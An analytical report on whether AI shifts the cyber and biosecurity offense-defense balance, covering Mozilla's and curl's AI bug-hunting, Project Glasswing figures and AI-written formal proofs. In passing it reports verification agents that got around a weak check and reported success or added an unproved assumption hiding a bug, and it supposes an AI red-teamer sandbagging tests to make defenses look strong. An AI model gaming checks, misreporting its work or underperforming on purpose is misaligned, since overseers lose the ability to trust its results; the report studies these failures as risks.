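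Slayton therefore concludes that any claim about the balance has to specify the operation, the goal and the adversaries, which fits the Countryland example. Newer data supports her. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reports that since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer a security incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. An average across all companies would hide this split. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* expects AI to leave a similar gap, in which some well-equipped companies may be able to use formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification) while others still run old software with too few security staff.

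CSIAC's slide deck *Is Defense Winning* (2025) proposes that defenders have supremacy when attackers struggle to achieve even simple goals against poorly resourced organizations. A defense-dominant world would have to meet this standard against well-funded attackers as well as ordinary ones.

### Why quiet years prove little

A country's record of avoiding disaster doesn't prove that defense has the advantage, because its enemies may fear punishment, have no interest in attacking, or be waiting. For example, a hostile state that has already broken into a power grid might save its access for a war.

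In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, Healey (2024) argues that the American government should measure the effects of deterrence separately from those of a more defensible internet. He thinks this is possible because states attack each other online repeatedly, so analysts can track changes in their behavior. The distinction matters for hardening because a repaired flaw stays repaired even in a crisis, when fear of punishment can disappear.

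A record with no successful attacks is stronger evidence for defense when it includes more serious attempts. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 failed attempts, we can be fairly confident that p is no higher than about 1 percent, since a higher value would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. After only ten, p could still be as high as 26 percent by the same standard. If nobody has tried, the record is no evidence about p, and defenders rarely know how many people have tried.

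### The dispute over deaths in war

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) draws a much more hopeful lesson from history. He points out that the share of people who die in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to tanks. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed defenses. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from these technologies.

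Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs to keep their own computers secure. Because each side has to both attack and defend, a technology that makes attacking easier may change little.

The main reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often and how long people fight. Strong defenses can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as they may have done in the First World War. The balance could therefore swing while the death rate stayed in the same range.

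The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. But territory is also a poor measure, since states can grow through purchase, marriage and better administration as well as conquest.

It also argues that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict on Tabarrok's graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several have in each century since. A commenter suggested another explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 percent of the local population, but it barely affected the global rate. The trend could therefore come from larger alliances as much as from deadlier weapons.

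More fundamentally, the graph can't show weapons that people could build but haven't used, as the writer gwern pointed out in a comment on Tabarrok's essay. A small number of nuclear bombs designed to spread radioactive material could make much of the planet uninhabitable, but no sane government has a use for them, and fewer than ten governments have been in a position to consider building them. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that Tabarrok's explanation also fails for someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen, because that person has nothing to defend.

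Tabarrok's evidence does support the narrower claim that new technology hasn't made war steadily deadlier for the average person, which is a reason to doubt predictions of constant catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about a single attack that nobody has tried, and an attacker whose victory would be permanent may need only one brief period of advantage.

### Indicators for software

Montenegro (2026) observes in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* that an attacker can prove an exploit works by running it, while defenders have no equally easy way to confirm that a defense holds. Attack counts can also be ambiguous. Google observed 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022, and Healey and Jain ask whether this means defenders were doing worse or detecting more of the zero-days in use.

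**Rediscovery.** When two teams search the same program independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. The estimate is the product of the two teams' totals divided by the number of flaws both teams found. If each team finds 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the program has about 100 flaws, and about 25 remain unfound. If only 5 are the same, it has about 500, and about 405 remain unfound.

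In 2017 researchers at RAND studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders would find only about 6 percent of them within a year. This low rate suggests programs contained many more flaws than people were finding. AI may be raising the rate. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when given a rough idea of what it concerned, and could have found it long before the public patch. But this is one case, and the agents had a hint.

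A high rediscovery rate can also be misleading. Suppose two teams use the same AI and each find 50 flaws, 45 of which are the same. The formula gives a total of about 56 flaws, even if the AI has missed hundreds that a different tool would find. Rediscovery is therefore a good measure only if the searchers use different methods.

**Time to exploitation.** Google tracks the time between the release of a patch and attackers' first use of the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released.

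Experts disagree about what this decline means. Healey and Jain, using figures up to 2023, suggested that attackers were hurrying because companies had begun to patch faster. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, treats the decline as a warning, since attackers now routinely strike before defenders have a patch to install.

The average can't settle this, because it combines attacks that come before a patch with those that come after. Suppose attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch and four others 20 days after theirs. The average is 8 days after the patch. If faster patching prevents two of the later attacks, the average falls to zero, even though there are fewer attacks and none came sooner. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers use only about one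 in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

The speed at which attackers exploit disclosed vulnerabilities is clearer bad news for defenders. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, estimates that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). The dashboard extrapolates to one minute for 2027. In one campaign against the print-management program PaperCut, an attacker went from setting up its tools to breaking into a real victim in under four hours. But fast entry doesn't always lead to serious damage. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* adds that the attacker reached 395 organizations but gained full administrative control at only 12 that investigators could identify.

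These times matter mainly relative to how long repairs take. CyberScoop and *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) both report typical delays of weeks or months, though the underlying studies measure from different starting points. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay, finm, explained why such delays could matter more as technology speeds up. A company that always needs ten days to approve a patch is safe from attackers who need 60 days but exposed to those who need one, even if its engineers now write patches in minutes.

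Time to patch can also exaggerate the danger, so the better measure is the time until the attack stops working. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* distinguishes systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated." For example, a company that switches off a vulnerable feature within an hour may be safe for the month it takes to test the patch.

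**Exploit prices.** Healey and Jain reported in 2025, citing the exploit buyer Crowdfense, that zero-days were getting more expensive. They count this as good news because a flaw that is harder to find should cost more. But prices also rise when more governments want to buy. Falling prices are ambiguous too. AI might lower them by making exploits easier to produce, which is bad for defenders, or by making rediscovery so common that a stored exploit soon stops working, which is good. Each price also applies to only one product, so a hospital can learn little about the security of its old scheduling system from the high price of an exploit for a new phone.

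**Test networks.** Researchers can also have AI attack a test network with defenses running. This shows directly whether a known attacker can beat a known defense, but a test network may lack the forgotten servers and tired staff of a real one.

### Indicators for biology

The longer a new pathogen goes undetected, the larger the outbreak is when people start to respond. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about 1,000 after 30 days and about a million after 60. Detection time depends on the pathogen. A system that spots an unusual pneumonia within two weeks may miss a virus whose symptoms take months to appear. Fast detection also helps only if people can then slow the spread.

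The reproduction number with defenses in place is a better measure. Suppose each infected person would infect six others without defenses. If filters, masks and tests prevent 80 percent of these infections, the number is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. If they prevent 85 percent, it is 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. But an attacker can choose a pathogen that spreads more easily. If each infected person would otherwise infect 12 others, preventing 85 percent of infections still leaves the number at 1.8. The disease can also keep spreading in a crowded prison or a poorly ventilated school when the national average is below 1.

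### A test that defense could fail

People can read almost any change in these indicators as good or bad news. Slayton's advice to specify the adversaries and the goal suggests that it would be better to state in advance what would count as failure and then pay people to cause it.

Suppose a government wants to know whether its water systems are secure. It builds a full replica of a treatment plant and announces that each attacking team will have $10 million, six months, the best AI available and one employee's password. The teams must be independent of the plant's suppliers, and they earn a large bonus if they stop the water for 24 hours.

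The number of attacks matters as much as their quality. If 30 independent teams fail, the chance that an attack succeeds could still be almost 10 percent. Showing that the chance is no more than 1 percent takes about 300 failures, which would cost $3 billion at $10 million each. AI could run many attacks cheaply, but 300 copies of one model would probably try similar things, so their failures would provide much less evidence than those of 300 different teams.

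The government would then repeat the test with each new generation of AI, once against the unchanged defenses and once against updated ones.

| Old defenses | Updated defenses | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Past hardening still works against better attackers |
| Fail | Hold | Defenders can keep up, but only with constant repairs |
| Fail | Fail | Attackers are gaining |

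If the result in the top row held for several generations, that would be good evidence that hardening can end this particular danger. The middle row would support Blank's view that defenders can never stop. Organizers could also keep raising the budget until a team succeeds. If the budget needed to succeed grows with each generation, defenders are gaining even if they haven't won.

Real attackers can bribe and threaten people, but test teams can't, so organizers should give the teams some of what those methods would obtain, such as the plant's blueprints. An AI tester that secretly wants to seize power might fail on purpose to make the defenses look strong, which is a reason to include human experts and several different models. Teams can't release a real pathogen to test biological defenses, but they could try to get an order for dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening, or release harmless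 particles in a station to see whether its filters remove them.

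## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

In the spring of 2026, the makers of some widely used programs could search their own code with an AI that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Their experience is the best evidence so far on whether a head start lets defenders remove flaws before attackers find them. The AI found flaws much faster than people had, but how quickly a project fixed them depended mostly on how many people it had to do the work.

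### Firefox

In February, Mozilla began checking its Firefox browser for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. According to TNW's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April.

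Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the method. Engineers point the model to one part of the code, tell it that the code contains a flaw, and ask it to find the flaw and build a test that triggers it. Running the test filters out suspected flaws that are plausible but can't be demonstrated. Mozilla had fewer than 15 false alarms, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

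Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, including those that people and older tools had found. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the average for 2025 as 21.5 a month. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. None had the top rating, which Mozilla reserves for flaws that are already public or in use by attackers. Even a high-severity flaw is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process that limits the damage. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla doesn't generally build working attacks to see which flaws are dangerous in practice, so nobody knows how many break-ins the 271 repairs prevented.

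Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively." Browser makers used to assume they would never find every flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a nearly unlimited budget. Human experts could find flaws that automated tools missed, and an attacker could have experts spend months looking for just one. If AI can find any flaw an expert can, the attacker's advantage shrinks.

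Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can detect but Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen the AI find anything that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that Firefox's flaws are finite, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes, because people designed the browser in parts they could understand. It warns that if AI-written programs outgrow human understanding, flaws may multiply faster than AI can find them.

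The argument is plausible, but the Firefox results don't yet confirm it. A search with one model led to 22 fixes, and one with its successor led to 271 more. Some of the increase came from better methods, since Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its own team found dozens of further flaws after the first batch. Either way, the first search missed most of the discoverable flaws. A later search could also find nothing because the searcher has reached its limit, even if flaws remain. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the old flaws in Firefox.

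A less famous result is better evidence that hardening can last. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which a program builds its objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the most privileged part of the browser rather than fixing each escape separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs of the AI's searches that it had tried many times to escape by this route and that the frozen prototypes had stopped it. Lasting security requires old defenses to hold against newer and stronger attackers, as this one did. But freezing prototypes blocks only one route, and the AI found other ways out of the sandbox.

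Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. One reader commented that the post had made them realize they hadn't updated Firefox on their phone, though the patch was two weeks old.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access program for defenders. Its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains several totals that are easy to confuse.

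| Count in May 2026 | What it covers | Who checked it | Known patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | High or critical flaws found by Anthropic and about 50 partners | Anthropic describes no outside check of the total | No total given |
| 23,019 | Suspected flaws of every severity in Anthropic's separate scan of open-source programs | Reviewers examined 1,752 and confirmed 1,587 | See the next row |
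| 1,596 | Flaws from the open-source work that Anthropic had reported | 1,129 went out without outside review | 97 |
| 530 | The high or critical flaws among those reported | A mixture of reviewers, maintainers and Claude | 75 |

Anyone can read and reuse the code of open-source programs, and many companies build their products on them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these programs. The figures of 1,596 and 97 come from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

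The best-checked findings are a fairly small share of the total. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the 23,019 suspected flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic engaged the firms, so they are not entirely independent of the company.

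Some of the confirmed flaws were clearly dangerous. One was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since patched it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Security researchers usually give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that time remained. Some developers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably not counting every patch. And many of the people responsible for the fixes were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

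### From a finding to an installed patch

Several groups have to act on a flaw before users are safe from it. Claude first flags a possible flaw, which may be a mistake. One of the outside firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic skips this review for some findings, for example when maintainers ask for them directly. The maintainers decide whether they agree and, if so, write, test and release a patch. Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the new version, including companies that have built it into their own products.

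Figures that Anthropic (2026) published on November 2 show how many findings had reached each step.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as valid | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087, of which 3,225 came directly from Anthropic |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
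| Users installed the patch | Not counted |

Findings pile up both before review and after they are reported to maintainers. More than 30,000 candidates had not yet reached an outside firm for review, and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. But adding reviewers would leave maintainers with more flaws to patch. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500, while the number of patched ones rose by about 530. The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

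The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may not have counted every patch and some unreviewed reports are surely false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its November totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates. Even if half of the remaining reports were worthless, the patches would cover only about a quarter of the rest. The 90-day window also explains much less of the backlog in November than it did in May.

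Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can't include flaws that nobody has patched yet, so it is less reassuring than it sounds.

A reported but unrepaired flaw does no harm as long as nobody else finds it. But Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, and the November figures came nearly seven months after Glasswing launched. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how quickly public models catch up, attackers can now find many of the flaws still waiting for repair, and defenders have lost most of their head start on them.

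Repairs went faster where companies owned the code. Anthropic says business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the difference to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The figure comes from the company selling the tool, but the explanation is believable, since a bank, unlike a volunteer project, can order its engineers to spend a month only on repairs.

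### Doubts about the data

Schneier had become more skeptical by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch and said there was "something fishy" about the data that he didn't understand. He objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, though a reader pointed out that he couldn't be sure of this without those details.

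Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers. But it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Once it releases the description, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the text, though this doesn't show that the finding was correct.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's records with each other about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. In 18 cases, the flaw was already patched when Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws,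 so he has a commercial interest too, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

His findings suggest that Anthropic's totals for serious flaws may be off by a factor of nearly two, but they don't weaken the conclusion that fixing flaws has fallen far behind finding them. If the ledger was right, not the dashboard, repair was further behind than Anthropic said.

### Whether one program runs out of flaws

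The most useful evidence on finding and fixing software flaws with AI comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago, still leads its development. Before he heard of Mythos Preview, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year.

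In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. It judged that three were behavior already described in the manual and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about the model mostly marketing, and wrote that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find.

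The next release of curl set a record for the number of confirmed flaws, although the program's flaws had seemed to be running out. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, counted 13 waiting for that release, and AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, puts the final number at 18. AISLE says that Stenberg's post about the single flaw set off a wave of searching. So the scan with Mythos Preview probably missed most of the flaws that other searchers found within weeks.

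In September an Anthropic researcher using a newer scanning tool reported a much worse flaw. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a real attack would very rarely succeed, because many conditions would have to be met at once and the usual result would be a crash. But his team rated the flaw as high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. As of May, curl's most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

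The record since then is mixed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that 41 of a scan's 45 findings were real problems, though he considers them trivial. He says AI now tends to find problems that no user has run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would try. Since curl has an almost infinite number of such combinations, he expects the reports to continue indefinitely.

This complicates Mozilla's claim that flaws are finite. A program like curl may have a practically endless supply of minor oddities but a shrinking supply of flaws that let an attacker in. Only the serious flaws need to run out for hardening to succeed. Curl's history fits this pattern reasonably well, because nearly all the flaws people have found in it since 2023 have been of low or medium severity. But a single high-severity discovery after so much searching shows that nobody should call the job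 finished.

Like Mozilla, Stenberg has not seen AI find a new kind of flaw, only more examples of familiar kinds. That is mildly encouraging, since Blank's endless race would be most likely if each new model revealed new kinds of attack. But a few months of experience with two programs can't rule that out. Learning whether serious flaws become rarer would require repeated scans of the same code with several models, each better than the last.

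### What the same AI can do in an attack

In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed how well Mythos Preview could attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. TNW reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any AI had done so, and averaged 22 steps. By May 22, according to Anthropic, AISI had found that the model could complete attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks.

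Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even a modest rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97 percent. In a real company, however, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

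The simulation shows that AI can break into some networks by itself, but not that it could defeat a well-funded security team. TNW adds that the model can't reliably attack well-defended organizations without human help.

Besides finding an unknown flaw, an intruder attacking a network has to move from one machine to the next, often by using weak settings or stolen passwords. Anthropic therefore advises organizations to require a second proof of identity at login, tighten their default settings and keep thorough logs, since these measures work even when a patch is late. A company that installs every Firefox update is still exposed if one stolen password opens all its servers.

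Unauthorized users got around the restriction on Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. They reached the model through a supplier's system by guessing its web address. Nothing suggests that they did serious harm with it, but a head start that depends on keeping a model private can end earlier than the model's owner plans.

### Large teams and small ones

Mozilla could handle hundreds of flaws because it had enough staff available. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that Mozilla is well resourced compared with many open-source projects. When the first hundred or so bugs arrived in February, Mozilla treated them as an emergency and brought in several engineering teams.

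Curl is also an unusually careful project, but it has far fewer people. By late May it was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the work each report creates. Somebody has to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, and explain it to the public. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this. His wife was worried about his health, and he had the same concern about his colleagues.

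In July the curl project stopped accepting security reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, and the maintainers went back to reviewing other people's improvements, which the reports had crowded out. He doesn't know whether attackers gained anything from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had.

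During the break, only customers with paid support contracts could still get help with security problems. No new companies signed up for one. Stenberg thinks this means commercial users weren't worried. It may also mean that companies have grown used to others maintaining the free software they rely on, which would be a worse sign for any plan that needs them to pay.

The rest didn't solve the problem. Curl had done nearly everything right, but it still had too few people. So on October 26, it began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers could help with the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws before users receive the fix.

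In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers secure open-source software, with part for patching flaws and part for automating the work. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but Stenberg had asked for money to hire developers. TNW (2026) reports that a person still has to approve every patch in the scanning service that Anthropic announced alongside the fund. Approval may become quick if AI writes most of the patches, but so far it takes the time of the same few people.

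With early access to a better AI, Mozilla's staff made roughly twenty times the usual number of repairs in a month, so Mozilla's hope of getting ahead of attackers is reasonable. But nobody has yet shown that a well-funded attacker would now fail against Firefox. Most open-source projects are far behind Mozilla, and until they have more people or can safely automate more repairs, attackers with similar AI may find many of their flaws before anyone fixes them.

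## Whether software can be proven secure

Mozilla and the curl project mostly fixed flaws one at a time. Programmers can avoid much of that work by making whole kinds of flaw impossible, either by using languages that rule out common mistakes or by proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Suppose a program reserves eight spaces for a username, and the ninth space holds a Y or an N for whether the user is an administrator. In C, an older language, a carelessly written program may copy in a nine-letter name without checking its length. An attacker who picks a nine-letter name ending in Y becomes an administrator. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program automatically checks the length and stops if the name is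 too long.

Google has favored such languages for new Android code since 2019, without rewriting all the old code. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws to 24 percent over six years, and from 223 flaws in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share below 20 percent for 2025. But the number of other flaws, calculated from the figures up to 2024, roughly doubled from about 70. Google may just have found more of them, but safer languages clearly didn't eliminate them.

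Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. People have also had much longer to search the older code. But even if Google has missed 99 of every 100 memory flaws in its Rust code, the rate would still be 50 times lower than in its C and C++ code.

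The one flaw was in a section marked "unsafe," where Rust lets programmers use operations the compiler can't check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such sections, because an operating system has to control hardware directly. A separate defense in Android would have turned an attack on this flaw into a crash.

Safer code also saves Google work. Its Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than its C++ changes, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This gives companies a reason to keep using Rust even if attacks become rare.

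### What a proof shows

Formal verification, or machine-checked proof, can also cover rules that a memory-safe language doesn't enforce, such as which users may read a file.

In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues use a small program to show how proof differs from testing. The program divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and the other with 8 and 16, together run every line of the program, and both succeed. But the program fails on −1 and 0 because it divides by zero.

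To verify the program, people first write a specification, for example that it never divides by zero. They then try to prove that the program meets it for every possible pair of numbers. The proof fails when the larger number is zero, which exposes the flaw, so they add a line that stops the program in that case. Now the proof is easy, because the program either stops before dividing or divides by a number that isn't zero. Finally, a separate program called a checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

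If the proof checker works, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof. But people still have to read the specification to check that it covers everything they want, because a program that does nothing would satisfy a specification that only rules out dividing by zero.

Klein and colleagues applied this method to seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, so one flaw in it can let an attacker do almost anything. They proved that seL4's C code always follows its specification, which rules out crashes and memory errors like the one with the username. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, and about 20 person-years of work, nine of which went into tools and methods. In the last stage alone, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or automated analysis.

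The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine code), some low-level code and about 1,200 lines of boot code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some types of processor. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the other assumptions remain. The proof also assumes that devices with direct access to memory, such as some disk controllers, won't overwrite the kernel.

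The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code. This is the developers' own account, but the contrast is persuasive because both kinds of code come from the same careful project.

Re-verifying code after a change used to take a lot of work. One change to less than 5 percent of seL4's code took about a person-year to re-verify. A bank that changes its software every week could not have kept its code verified.

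### Proofs written by AI

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, which fills in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27 percent in Lean, which usually requires more detailed proofs. On an older test that required only Dafny proofs, the best score rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. AI has also begun to reproduce the work on seL4. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a test drawn from that project.

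Larger programs are harder to verify because their parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 multi-part projects with 2,705 specifications in total, allowing 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote code and proofs that met 87.3 percent of the specifications, but it completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. A program with even one unproved specification may still contain the flaw an attacker needs.

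With more time and expert guidance, AI agents have verified a whole kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long. The project took 102 days, cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Even if both researchers worked full-time, the project took little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

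The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team had to develop many of its methods and Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who closely supervised the agents. Their proof also doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets, while seL4's proof now does, within limits. In other ways their proof covers more, since it includes the boot code and the low-level code and applies to a machine with several processor cores running at once.

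Other estimates of the savings vary widely. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the Lean language, describes a researcher who used Claude to verify part of a programming language for smart contracts in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five or six months. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had an agent write 77,700 lines of verified security software, and estimates that supervising it cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand.

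AI also makes proofs easier to maintain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an AI agent to update their proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes, and the longest took about 12 hours. Most of the updates were far simpler than the seL4 change that took a year, but they suggest that software no longer has to stay unchanged once it is verified.

### Errors that survive a proof

An agent can meet every formal requirement and still produce bad software. Philipp found that one program had passed every proof despite a mix-up in how it derived its encryption keys. Another program worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. In one case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a program that agents had verified but that could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof didn't cover the step that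 displayed the result. The agents' own tests passed, and only independent checks exposed the problem.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble. An agent that couldn't complete one proof changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a real bug. Late in the project, they also learned that their crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that the computer got a fresh disk at every restart. An agent had recorded this in its notes, but they hadn't read that far.

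These cases are relevant to Kokotajlo's worry that people may have to rely on hostile AIs to build their defenses. A proof is unusual in that a checker can reject a false one no matter who wrote it. A hostile AI could more easily cause harm through the specification, by leaving out an important rule. So people have to read the specification closely, and it can be long. To know exactly what the main xv6 theorem guarantees, someone would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor, compared with only 6,657 lines in the kernel itself.

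### Buterin's endgame

Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. Once everyone has AI that can find bugs or verify code, he expects developers to run it on every new version and find all the bugs before release. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates in software made with the best security techniques, but the chart is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled it and a falling rate may never reach zero. The later xv6 project is much better evidence that AI can help remove the flaws from a small program.

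He allows two exceptions. The first is software whose purpose is hard to describe. A photo-sharing app may follow its rules and still show someone's picture to their abusive former partner, because nobody thought to write a rule against it. The second is software that isn't critical to security, where he expects companies to use better tools to write more code or cut costs rather than to make each program safer.

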